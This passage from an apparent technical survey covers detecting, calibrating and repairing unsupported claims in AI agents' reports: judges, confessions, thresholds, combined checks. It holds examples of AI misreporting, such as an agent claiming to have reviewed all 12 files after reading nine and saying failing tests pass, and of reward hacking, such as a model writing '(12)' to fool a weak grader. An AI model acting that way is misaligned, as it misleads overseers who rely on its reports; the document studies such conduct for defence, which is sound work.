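| Fresh context, text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

The text-only review clearly beat the second review in the same conversation, but its lead over a single self-review could be due to chance. Song excluded one self-review run because its records could not be verified, and including it would have made that lead statistically significant. The precision figures are probably too low, since any real error that Song hadn't planted counted as a false alarm.

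One possible reason for the small gain is that Song's prompt asked for a list of problems, while Khullar and colleagues asked for a score. Asking a model to list problems may make it look for faults in its own work, although neither study tested this directly.

None of Song's reviewers received source documents, so the experiment measured how well they found errors in general. To check support, the harness should send the reviewer each claim with its evidence, but not the agent's explanation of why the claim is sound. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) makes a similar argument for long-running agents: a judge should grade signals recorded in external systems, not the agent's account of what it did. When such a signal is exact, as with the two failed tests behind claim 2, ordinary code can compare it with the claim, so the result doesn't depend on how lenient a model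 is.

### Hiding the draft from the checker

A checker that sees a claim may look for ways to agree with it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MARCH*, avoid this by having the checker answer questions without seeing the draft. One model plays three roles:

1. The solver writes an answer from a set of documents.
2. The proposer turns the answer into pairs of questions and short answers.
3. The checker receives only the questions and the documents, and answers the questions itself.

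Software then compares the two sets of answers. During training, the checker answers each question several times and the majority answer counts. The model receives a reward of 0 if every pair of answers matches and −1 if any pair differs.

For claim 4 of the worked report, the question could be "How many retries does guide A recommend at most?" The checker would answer "three", which matches the claim. For claim 5, the question could be "What does guide A give as the main cause of outages?" The checker would find no answer in the guide, so the claim would fail. Asking "Do five retries cause most outages?" instead would reveal the claim and invite agreement.

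Training Llama 3.1 8B this way raised its share of factually consistent answers from 55% to about 75% across two benchmarks. On a third, which tests whether a long document supports an answer, the score rose from 57% to as much as 85%. These gains come from the whole training scheme, so they don't show how much hiding the draft contributed. Li and colleagues also chose the model version with the best average score on the test benchmarks, so its scores would probably be somewhat lower on new material. An agent can use the three roles without training, but these results don't measure how well that works.

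### Rewording to hide the author

If a judge favors text because it recognises its own style, changing the style should reduce the bias. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) tested this with five models that answered questions about long passages and then judged pairs of answers. Replacing two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise the answer as its own and to choose it when the answer was wrong.

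They then had the judge paraphrase the competing answer, so that both answers had the judge's style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose. With the style differences gone, the judge favored the answer it agreed with.

Rewording is therefore a poor remedy for unsupported claims. If the model has learned from training that retries often cause outages, it may accept claim 5 however it is worded.

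### Training a separate honest account

OpenAI has trained models to follow an answer with a "confession" that states what the answer was supposed to do, whether it did so, and any uncertainties. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that training rewards the confession only for honesty. A model that admits to cheating keeps whatever reward the cheating earned.

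The confession's grader can also make mistakes, but Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the reward. Suppose a genuine solution to a hard coding task has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the task's grader. Training then favors the trick. Falsely denying the trick might also fool the confession's grader half the time, but the model can easily show how the trick worked. If the confession's grader accepts that admission more than half the time, training favors admitting the trick.

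One experiment used a deliberately weak grader. One task required sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the grader became worse at spotting failures in the answers. It also scored the model's confessions, but their accuracy still rose to nearly 100%.

Confessions can miss unsupported content in two ways. Barak and colleagues found that models are less likely to confess when they failed because they were confused, and a confused agent may sincerely believe that an invented finding is real. A confession also covers only the questions someone thought to ask. Confessions may work better for claim 1, where the agent's context shows which files it opened, than for a subtle misreading of a source.

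The model writes its confession in the same conversation as its answer, an arrangement that Khullar and colleagues found makes judgements lenient. Barak and colleagues see an advantage in it, because the model can still draw on the internal activity that produced the answer. They had not yet tested whether models confess more accurately about their own answers than about other models'. Training for honest confessions may offset the leniency, but these studies don't compare the two effects.

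An admission can also be wrong. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B admitted to inventing citations on 8 of 40 questions, although nobody had trained it to invent them. Two Qwen models each admitted to it on 1 of 40. Some of Llama's admissions may have been true, since ordinary models do invent citations, but it admitted to three unrelated traits at similar rates. After an admission, the agent should therefore check the claim rather than remove it automatically.

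*Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reviewer in an adapter that stays off while the model writes its main answer, so training the reviewer can't change how the model does its normal work.

### When a second model helps

A different model has a different style and will make some different errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reused the 30 texts with their 150 planted errors and added reviewers from OpenAI and Google. All the reviews in this comparison used only the text.

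| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 twice | 64 (42.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 85 (56.7%) |

GPT-5.4 alone found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together, so much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer on this task. The mixed pair was not clearly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews. All the texts were in Korean, but most of Claude's reviews in the first run were in English. The software that counted the errors relied partly on matching Korean keywords, so it may have undercounted the errors Claude found.

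Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker second model, had an F1 score of 24% to 27%, no better than Claude's single self-review. The best reviewer may also depend on the material, since Claude scored higher on its own code while every outside reviewer scored higher on the tutorials. Song did not test these differences for significance.

Different models also make some of the same mistakes. In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 56.7% of the errors, compared with about 64% if their successes had been independent. Song also cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Choosing at random among three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more similar errors, so two leading models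 may agree on a popular misconception.

Adding judges helps only partly, for the same reason. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote among five judges from different model families, which reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

A second model can add false alarms. By a rough keyword count, 9.4% of the outside reviewers' false alarms in Song's experiment came from gaps in their own knowledge, and most of these flagged a real feature or tool as nonexistent. An agent that has just read about a new product should give the checker the page it read, because the checker may otherwise reject a supported claim if its training data predates the product.

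### What self-checking still offers

The agent's own model has the full conversation and can check a draft with little extra computation. It may detect that a sentence came from a discarded plan, or that a file it was supposed to open never loaded, while an outside checker receives only what the harness selects. But more context doesn't always improve a review. In Song's first experiment, a fresh reviewer given the original request and the text found fewer errors than one given only the text, though the difference in their F1 scores could be due to chance.

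Self-checks keep much of their value despite the bias. An AUROC of 0.89 is still far better than chance, and asking the model to list weak claims as it drafts can remove some of them before a more demanding check. Because the bias favors approval, a model's objection to its own claim is usually more informative than its approval. The agent can respond to an objection by searching for evidence, but the model's approval shouldn't exempt a claim from an outside check.

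## Setting thresholds and calibrating the checks

Whichever model runs a check, the agent has to use the score to decide whether to flag the claim or let it through. If a judge gives claim 5 of the worked report a support score of 0.6, the agent can't treat that as a 60% chance that the claim is supported until someone has compared the judge's scores with hand-labelled claims.

### From a raw score to a probability

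The developer starts by collecting claims from the agent's reports and having people label each one as supported or unsupported by its evidence. The labellers shouldn't see the judge's verdict, because seeing it tends to bias their answers towards the judge's. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) displayed the verdict.

The sample also needs enough unsupported claims. If 10% of claims are unsupported, a sample of 300 will contain only about 30 of them. Even a check that catches all 30 could have a true miss rate of nearly 10%.

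The developer then groups the claims by score and compares each score with the share that had support. Here is an invented sample of 100 claims:

| Judge's score | Claims | Supported | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 15 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of claims in each group. If group $b$ has $n_b$ of the $N$ claims, an average score of $s_b$ and an observed share of $o_b$, then

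$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|o_b - s_b| = 0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.10$$

The judge's scores are too extreme, since the high ones are too high and the low one is too low. Platt scaling corrects this kind of error with two numbers, $w$ and $b$, fitted to the labels. In the version used by Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, a raw score $s$ becomes

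$$s' = \sigma\left(w \ln\frac{s}{1-s} + b\right)$$

where $\sigma$ converts the result back to a number between 0 and 1. The best fit for the table is about $w = 0.64$ and $b = -0.10$, which changes 0.9 to 0.79, 0.6 to 0.54 and 0.2 to 0.27. The ECE falls to about 0.02, but that figure is flattering because it comes from the claims used for the fit. Yeh and colleagues fitted their correction on 30% of each dataset and tested it on the other 70%.

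Platt scaling doesn't change the order of the scores as long as $w$ is positive, so it can't help a judge distinguish supported claims from unsupported ones. A low ECE doesn't show that a judge can do this either. A judge that gave all 100 claims a score of 0.61, the share that are supported, would have an ECE of 0 even though it couldn't tell any of them apart.

It helps to ask the judge for a numerical score. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that numerical scores worked better than yes-or-no answers when language models filtered claims, and that averaging several scores for the same claim helped further.

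### Choosing a cut-off from costs

Let $p$ be the calibrated probability that a claim is unsupported, $M$ the cost of a miss and $F$ the cost of a false alarm. Letting the claim through has an expected cost of $pM$, and flagging it has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the agent should flag every claim with more than a 1/11 (about 9%) chance of being unsupported. Equivalently, it should flag any claim whose probability of being supported is below about 0.91.

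This strictness follows from treating a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm. Of the 50 claims that the judge scored 0.9, 10 were unsupported. Letting all 50 through produces 10 misses, for a penalty of 100 units, while flagging them all produces 40 false alarms, for a penalty of 40. If a miss were only twice as bad as a false alarm, letting them through would carry a penalty of 20 units and would be the better choice.

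Poor calibration can lead to the wrong choice. If a miss costs five times as much as a false alarm, the cut-off for support is 5/6, or about 0.83. The group passes with its raw score of 0.9, at a cost of 50, but is flagged with its corrected score of 0.79, at a cost of 40.

How much harm a checking error does depends on the claim and on what happens when a claim is flagged. A false alarm does almost no harm if it only triggers an automatic search of the log, but it does much more if it interrupts a person. An agent may therefore need several thresholds rather than a single default such as GSAR's 0.80.

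Some developers avoid estimating how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm by choosing the threshold that maximises Youden's $J$, which is 1 minus the sum of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. But this weights the two rates equally, which still implies a relative badness. If 10% of claims are unsupported, it treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm.

Yu and colleagues used $J$ and 200 labelled cases to set the threshold for LatentAudit, which monitors a model's internal activity. Repeatedly resampling those cases changed the threshold, but the monitor's F1 score varied by only about 0.02. However, half of those cases were unsupported, whereas a random sample of 200 claims from an agent's reports might contain only 20 unsupported ones, which would make the threshold less stable.

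### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal methods choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen level, provided that new cases resemble the labelled ones. Chen and colleagues describe a version that deletes low-scoring claims:

1. Score every claim in $n$ labelled reports.
2. For each report, find the lowest threshold at which every claim scoring above it is correct.
3. Sort these $n$ thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable error rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
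4. In each new report, keep only the claims that score above that threshold.

An agent can use labels that record whether each claim is supported instead of whether it is correct. If claim 5 scored 0.7 and no other unsupported claim in the worked report scored higher, that report's threshold would be 0.7. With 99 labelled reports and $\alpha = 0.1$, the developer would use the 90th-lowest threshold. A new report of the same kind has its own threshold, which is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions relative to the other 99, so there is at least a 90% chance that the 90th-lowest threshold is high enough for it.

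The guarantee applies to whole reports, so at most about one in ten should still contain an unsupported claim. That rate is an average over all reports, and it may be higher for some kinds. Guaranteeing a rate of 1% would require at least 99 labelled reports. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, and the only safe choice is to delete every claim.

An agent can also satisfy the guarantee by deleting everything, because an empty report contains no errors. Chen and colleagues found that strict targets often left nothing useful, so they also measured how many outputs kept at least one claim.

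The guarantee failed when new cases differed from the labelled ones. Chen and colleagues set thresholds using claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to claims from small open models. The share of error-free outputs sometimes fell below the guaranteed level, most clearly in mathematics. It also dropped sharply when they replaced 10% to 50% of the correct claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the labelled set brought the share back to the guaranteed level, but the stricter threshold left many more outputs empty.

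The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the labels. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a language model to label its claims and warns that the model's systematic errors weaken the guarantee. If the labels come from a lenient judge, the method guarantees only that the judge would approve the report. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a stricter threshold can't make up for an unreliable score.

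No threshold can make a test of support accept every true claim and reject every false one. Li and Song (2026) prove this in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* by comparing two worlds that produce the same evidence. Suppose the payment provider opened in 2011 in one world and in 2013 in the other, and none of the agent's sources gives the date. A rule based only on those sources must treat the claim "The payment provider opened in 2011" the same way in both worlds. Without more evidence, it will either reject the claim in the first world, where it is true, or accept it in the second, where it is false.

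### Checking the judge by hand

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study of 5,851 coding sessions shows why a judge needs validation. They used a language model to decide whether the log supported claims that simple matching rules could not settle. They then labelled 99 of these claims by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts.

| Hand label | Judge passed | Judge flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
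| Supported | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| Unsupported | 37 | 26 | 63 |
| Total | 66 | 33 | 99 |

The judge missed 37 of the 63 unsupported claims (59%) and wrongly flagged 7 of the 36 supported ones (19%). It agreed with the hand labels on 56% of the claims, compared with the 45% expected by chance given how often each verdict occurred. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusions from the judge's overall finding that 35.3% of claims were unsupported.

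Their first labelling scheme included a "partial" option, which accounted for 77% of the labels. Those labels were of little use for measuring the judge's errors, so they relabelled the claims with only two options.

### Correcting an observed flag rate

If a judge's error rates are known, the developer can estimate how many claims are unsupported from how many the judge flags. Let $u$ be the true share of unsupported claims, $m$ the miss rate and $a$ the false-alarm rate. The judge flags a share $1-m$ of the unsupported claims and a share $a$ of the supported ones, so the total flag rate is

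$$f = u(1-m) + (1-u)a$$

Solving for $u$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

$$u = \frac{f - a}{1 - m - a}$$

Suppose the judge flags 30% of the claims in a new set of reports. With the error rates from the 99 claims, $u$ is (0.300 − 0.194)/(0.413 − 0.194), or about 48%. The flag rate would be well below the share of unsupported claims because the judge misses so many of them.

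If only 10% of claims were unsupported, the same judge would overstate the problem by flagging about 22% of all claims. Its flag rate is a lower bound on the share of unsupported claims only if that share is more than about a quarter.

The estimate of 48% is also very imprecise. The denominator, which equals Youden's $J$, is only 0.22, so each percentage-point change in the flag rate moves the estimate by 4.6 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the uncertainty from both the new claims and the labelled ones. For 1,000 new claims and these 99 labels, the 95% interval runs from 0% to about 89%. Very small samples can produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one of the two error rates for a film catalogue rested on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were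 below zero.

The 59% miss rate and 19% false-alarm rate also depend partly on how many claims Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich took from each of the judge's verdict categories, because they sampled by category instead of at random from all claims. If the judge had flagged only 10% of all the claims it considered, the same labels would imply a miss rate of 86% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

This kind of sample gives a better estimate of how often each verdict is wrong, provided the claims within each category were chosen at random. Of the claims the judge passed, 37 of 66 (56%) were unsupported, as were 26 of the 33 (79%) it flagged. If the judge flagged 30% of similar claims, the share unsupported would be 0.3 × 0.79 + 0.7 × 0.56, or about 63% instead of 48%.

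Lee and colleagues explain that the Rogan–Gladen correction assumes the judge's miss and false-alarm rates are the same in the new reports as in the labelled ones, while the other method assumes each verdict is equally reliable in both. The second assumption usually fails when the share of unsupported claims changes. Labelling a random sample of claims from the new reports avoids the choice between 48% and 63%.

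A human-labeled sample may be enough for the estimate without the judge. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a public collection of human preferences between models' answers. None was accurate enough for its corrected verdicts to give a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. The judge is still useful for deciding which individual claims to flag.

### Better calibration without better answers

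In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) tested calibration where public databases hold the correct answers. They gave four models 528 prompts about molecules and crystals. Software extracted checkable details, such as molecular formulas, from the responses and compared them with the databases. They used the share of checked details that passed as a score for whether the model's answer was correct.

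| Score | Test items | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model | 958 | 0.139 |
| Share of claims passing the checks | The same 958 | 0.093 |
| Share passing, before Platt scaling | A separate 484 | 0.111 |
| Share passing, after Platt scaling | The same 484 | 0.060 |

The share of passing claims was better calibrated than the models' own confidence, which averaged 87% while 83% of the answers were correct. Scaling improved its calibration further. The fair comparison is between 0.111 and 0.060, because the 0.093 figure comes from a different set.

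Scaling improved the Brier score less, from 0.121 to 0.111. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a score and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). Unlike ECE, it also penalises scores that don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Giving every item a score of 0.81, the overall share correct, would have produced an ECE of 0 but a Brier score of 0.154.

When a claim failed the check, Polat and colleagues also had the software give the model the database value and prompt it to answer again. The error rate for molecular formulas fell from 22% to 4%. Accuracy did not change significantly (83% before, 80% after) on 52 tasks that used such facts to reach a final answer, such as calculating a molar mass.

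The checks covered the named objects but not the calculations that followed. In an audit of 205 flags, 203 were irrelevant to the final answer. The corrections fixed only 28% of the errors that had reached an answer, and asking the model again made 8% of the correct answers wrong. When the software also checked the calculated quantity, accuracy rose to 90%. Most of that gain came from one model, Qwen3-235B, which improved from 73% to 100%.

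Polat and colleagues express the balance between repairs and damage in a formula. Let $e_0$ be the initial error rate, $d$ the share of errors flagged, $r$ the share of flagged errors repaired, $a$ the false-alarm rate and $k$ the share of falsely flagged claims that a new attempt makes wrong. The error rate after correction is

$$e_1 = e_0(1 - dr) + (1 - e_0)ak$$

For molecular formulas, $e_0$ was 0.22, $d$ was 0.82 and $r$ was 0.97. With few false alarms, these values give a predicted error rate of 4.5%, close to the observed 4%. If a model makes almost no errors, only the second term matters, and flagging can only do harm. When each flag triggers a rewrite, a developer can use $k$ to estimate the harm from a false alarm.

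Even a database check needs a person to review its flags. In one case, software flagged 116 values for band gap, an electrical property of materials, but 107 of them were correct. The models had given experimental values, while the database held computed ones, which are typically lower. Calibration can't correct this kind of error because the check uses the wrong reference.

### When the subject or the model changes

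A threshold set for one kind of work may fail on another because the share of unsupported claims changes. In *HalluScan* (2026), 93% of answers to scientific questions contained hallucinations, compared with 2.5% of answers to common-sense questions. Thresholds tuned on subjects with many hallucinations reached an F1 score of only 0.06 on the common-sense questions, where flagging every answer would have scored about 0.05.

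If only that share has changed, the developer can adjust a calibrated probability without refitting the score. Convert the probability to odds, then multiply by the ratio of the new overall odds to the old ones. Suppose a claim has a 30% chance of being unsupported, based on reports in which 10% of claims were unsupported. In reports where only 2% are, the odds become

$$\frac{0.30}{0.70} \times \frac{0.02/0.98}{0.10/0.90} \approx 0.079$$

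This is a probability of about 7%. A claim that was well above the 1/11 cut-off is now below it.

The adjustment doesn't work if the scores behave differently in the new subject. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) tested two detectors that mostly did well within single subjects. When the subjects were combined, the detectors' AUROC fell to 0.57 and 0.60, because a score that was normal in one subject was suspicious in another. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of detection studies, reports that training a detector on more labels often improves its accuracy on familiar material but makes it less portable. Vaddi and Vaddi likewise conclude that their detectors need new labels and retraining for each subject.

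Some calibration corrections can carry over to new questions. Yeh and colleagues fitted Platt scaling on one set of questions and applied it to another. Calibration error fell by 12% to 62% in all 18 combinations of confidence signal and question set. They found that this depends on the scores being wrong in the same direction in both sets. A correction for overconfidence would make underconfident scores worse. Yu and colleagues reused their monitor's settings on a different subject, and its AUROC fell by only 2 to 3 points. But AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so this result doesn't show whether the old threshold still gave acceptable error rates.

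A new version of the agent's model can also invalidate the error rates. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large graded biology answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The judge's $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but correcting both models' results with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

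Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A third method started from the share of correct answers in the hand labels and gave the judge less influence when it was inaccurate. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of a 15-point lead was too large.

The developer can run a new judge on the existing labelled claims, but needs fresh labels if the agent changes, because its claims and mistakes may be different. Even a change in formatting can matter. In the chemistry study, half of the formulas from Claude Haiku 4.5 were wrong, but the software caught almost none of them because it could not read the subscript characters the model used.

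### Giving a blocklist an error rate

A vocabulary blocklist shows only whether a pattern matched, so it has no score to scale. The developer can still measure its errors by labelling the claims that match and a sample of those that don't.

The pruned list in the earlier invented example matched 66 of 1,000 claims, 36 of them unsupported. Matches are rare, so the developer can label them all, plus a random sample of 200 of the other 934 claims. If 14 of the 200 (7%) are unsupported, about 65 of the 934 probably are too. The estimated miss rate is 65/(65 + 36), or 64%. This estimate depends on only 14 unsupported claims, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 75%.

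The developer has to scale up the sample in this way because most of the claims that the list let through were never labelled. Counting only the labelled claims would give 14 misses out of 50 unsupported claims, a miss rate of 28%, which is too low.

The rule for weighing misses against false alarms can also be used to choose which patterns to put on the list. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a pattern is worth including when more than 1/11 of the flags it adds are correct. In the same example, at least 36% of the flags added by "verified" were correct, well above that cut-off. For "earlier", which the pruned list leaves out, the share could be as low as 3%, so including it could do more harm than good.

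## Combining the checks, acting on a flag and testing the result

None of the checks described so far catches all five unsupported claims in the worked report. An agent needs several checks, a rule for acting on their flags, and a test of the whole system.

### A working order

The agent should start with exact checks that need little computation and leave the uncertain ones that need more for last. *ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) follows this rule in a system of 30 agents that turns a research project into a paper. Ordinary code recomputes the numbers and confirms that each quotation appears in its source. Language models handle only the questions that require reading, such as whether a cited paper supports a sentence.

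For an agent's report, the order could be:

1. List the claims, and run the word list on the first draft to mark where to look.
2. Use code to check addresses, quotations and arithmetic.
3. Compare claims about the agent's work with the log.
4. Give a judge in a fresh context each remaining claim with its evidence.
5. Use the model's own signals to decide which claims without evidence to look up first, then judge them against what the search finds.
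6. Send a person the most important claims and those on which the checks disagree.

A failed exact check, such as B's missing page, is enough to reject a claim before a lenient judge can approve it. A claim that passes, such as claim 5 with its working link, still needs a judge.

| Claim | Address and page check | Word list | Log comparison | Judge with guide A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "I reviewed all 12 files" | – | Flags "all 12 files" | Catches it: 9 files read | – |
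| 2. "The test suite passes" | – | Flags "passes" | Catches it: 2 failures | – |
| 5. "Five retries cause most outages [A]" | Passes it | Misses it | – | Catches it: nothing in A about causes |
| 6. "A study found the same [B]" | Catches it: no such page | Flags "a study found" | Confirms that the agent never opened B | – |
| 7. "As we established earlier, the timeout is safe" | – | Flags "as we established" | Catches it: no such finding | – |

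A word-list flag only sends a claim to another check, so claims 1, 2 and 7 depend on the log comparison, and claim 5 depends on the judge. Most of these claims can be settled by only one of the four checks.

### Combined error rates

Suppose three checks miss 40%, 50% and 60% of unsupported claims. If their misses are independent, 12% of unsupported claims get past all three (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6). If the two weaker checks catch nothing that the best one misses, the combined miss rate is still 40%. Checks that share a model or a source tend to miss the same claims, which pushes the combined miss rate towards 40%.

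False alarms accumulate too. If the three checks wrongly flag 5%, 10% and 15% of supported claims, and any flag counts, the combined rate with independent errors is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85, or 27%. The agent can reduce it by requiring two flags, at the cost of more misses. For 1,000 claims, 100 of them unsupported, independence gives:

| Rule | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims flagged | Precision |
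|---|---|---|---|
| Any check flags the claim | 88 of 100 | 246 of 900 | 26% |
| At least two checks flag it | 50 of 100 | 23 of 900 | 68% |

One flag may be enough to trigger an automatic search, while two may be a better condition for interrupting a person.

Repeating one check can also catch more errors. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had GPT-5.4 answer 160 cardiology questions from memory. GPT-4.1-mini then compared each claim in the answers with passages from European guidelines. They tried four ways of searching the guidelines and ran the check three times with each. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct errors they identified, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%.

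Independent runs would have caught about 73% to 80%, so the gain looks nearly ideal. But the 59 errors exclude any that every run missed. Each run also seems to have started from a newly written answer, so some apparent misses may be errors that weren't in that run's answer.

A physician who reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts found 5 errors. Masimov and colleagues adjusted for how they chose the sample and estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong. That is about 452 claims across all the runs (95% interval 95 to 963), compared with 284 real errors among the flagged claims.

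Agreement between checks still helped show which verdicts were right. When all four search methods led to a flag on a claim, the flag was right 56% of the time, compared with 26% when only one did. A second model disputed 11 of the accepted claims in the physician's sample, and 3 of those claims were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89. The numbers are small, but they support sending disputed claims to a person first.

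### Choosing a repair

The right response depends on what is wrong with the claim.

| Fault | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist, and a search finds no other | Delete the claim | Claim 6 |
| The evidence supports something smaller | Narrow the wording | Claim 1 becomes "I reviewed 9 of the 12 files" |
| The evidence contradicts the claim | Correct it to match the record | Claim 2 becomes "41 tests pass and 2 fail" |
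| The claim could be true, but the source doesn't support it | Fetch evidence, or delete the claim if there is none | Claim 5 |
| The agent reports work it never did | Do the work, or withdraw the claim | Claim 7: test the timeout |
| The agent can't finish the work | Deliver the report and state the gap | Three files remain unread |

The refinement agent in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) uses a shorter version of this rule. It keeps supported claims, corrects contradicted ones, and qualifies or removes the rest.

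Deleting a flagged claim is a poor response when part of it is sound. Yang and colleagues discuss the agent that tested a plugin with a stand-in program and promised that the plugin would start normally. They suggest that the agent report the successful test, name the stand-in, and add that it has not yet checked whether the plugin starts in the real program. The reader then learns what the agent achieved and what to try next.

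A repair can also affect other claims. If claim 8, the advice to lower the retry limit, had depended on claim 5, the agent would have had to withdraw or rebuild claim 8 too. A repair takes less work to check if the agent has recorded these dependencies. *KAPPA* (2026), a system that checks proofs in statistics papers, redid only the affected part after a correction to a false lemma. Redoing that part took 17 minutes and cost $5.06.

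### RARR and Chain-of-Verification

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that automatically repairs a finished text. The system writes questions about the text and searches the web for each one. A model then decides whether the text and the evidence give the same answer. The system edits the text only if they disagree, and it rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or half of the original length.

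Gao and colleagues measure two results. Attribution is the share of sentences that the evidence fully supports. Preservation compares the original text $x$ with the revised text $y$:

$$\text{preservation} = I \times \max\left(1 - \frac{\text{Lev}(x,y)}{\text{length}(x)},\ 0\right)$$

Here $I$ is 1 if a human reader decides that the edit fully keeps the original intent, and 0 otherwise. $\text{Lev}(x,y)$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns $x$ into $y$. Correcting "I reviewed all 12 files" to "I reviewed 9 of the 12 files" takes 8 changes, and the original sentence has 23 characters, so the edit's preservation is at most 0.65, even though the correction is minimal.

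The two measures should be used together because an editor could reach 100% attribution by replacing the whole text with any page it found. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that EFEC, an earlier trained editor, raised attribution by 12.9 points on one set of questions but kept the original intent in only 16% of cases.

In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023), a single model drafted an answer, wrote questions to test it, answered those questions and revised the draft. In the versions that worked better, the model answered the questions without seeing the draft, as in MARCH.

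For biographies by Llama 65B, the share of supported facts rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. On average, each biography lost about 3.8 unsupported facts and half a supported one. Lists of people with a given profession and birthplace lost a larger share of their correct content. Wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, and correct names from 0.59 to 0.38.

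The model answered its questions from memory. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a later version that answers them from documents, fetches more documents when confidence is low and marks for the user any claims it can't verify.

### Whether repair removes the fault or only the flag

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared three repair methods on 916 answers that a detector had flagged. A Qwen model marked 3,014 of the 7,926 claims in those answers for repair. The same model and two from other families, Llama and Gemma, then judged whether each finished answer still contained unsupported content.

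| Repair | Claims kept | Still judged unsupported by Qwen | Still judged unsupported by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% |
| Delete the claim | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% |
| Replace it with source text, or delete it | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite it, with the other two as fallbacks | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% |

The ranking of the repairs is more reliable than the percentages, because the judges also found unsupported content in most of the answers that human annotators considered clean. The measure favors deletion because it doesn't penalize removing supported claims, and deletion removed many of them in this test. Only 40% of the marked claims that the researchers could match to human annotations were unsupported. The system also edited 83.5% of the clean answers.

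Some repairs passed a check for support but made the answer worse. In one case, the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a source sentence about its menu, so the answer no longer described the ambiance.

Masimov and colleagues traced what happened to each flagged claim when GPT-5.4 rewrote it, for up to three rounds. Of the 59 distinct errors, rewriting fully corrected 38 and made 8 weaker but defensible. Of 75 claims that the checker had flagged by mistake, rewriting turned 15 into errors. Rewriting also introduced 17 of the 49 real errors that were still flagged in the final answers.

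The loop ended with no flags left in 85% to 95% of cases, but those answers could still contain errors that the checker missed. The reported rate of real errors in final answers, 1.7%, has the same limit because it counts only errors that the checker still flagged at the end. The physician's review suggests that the checker missed many more.

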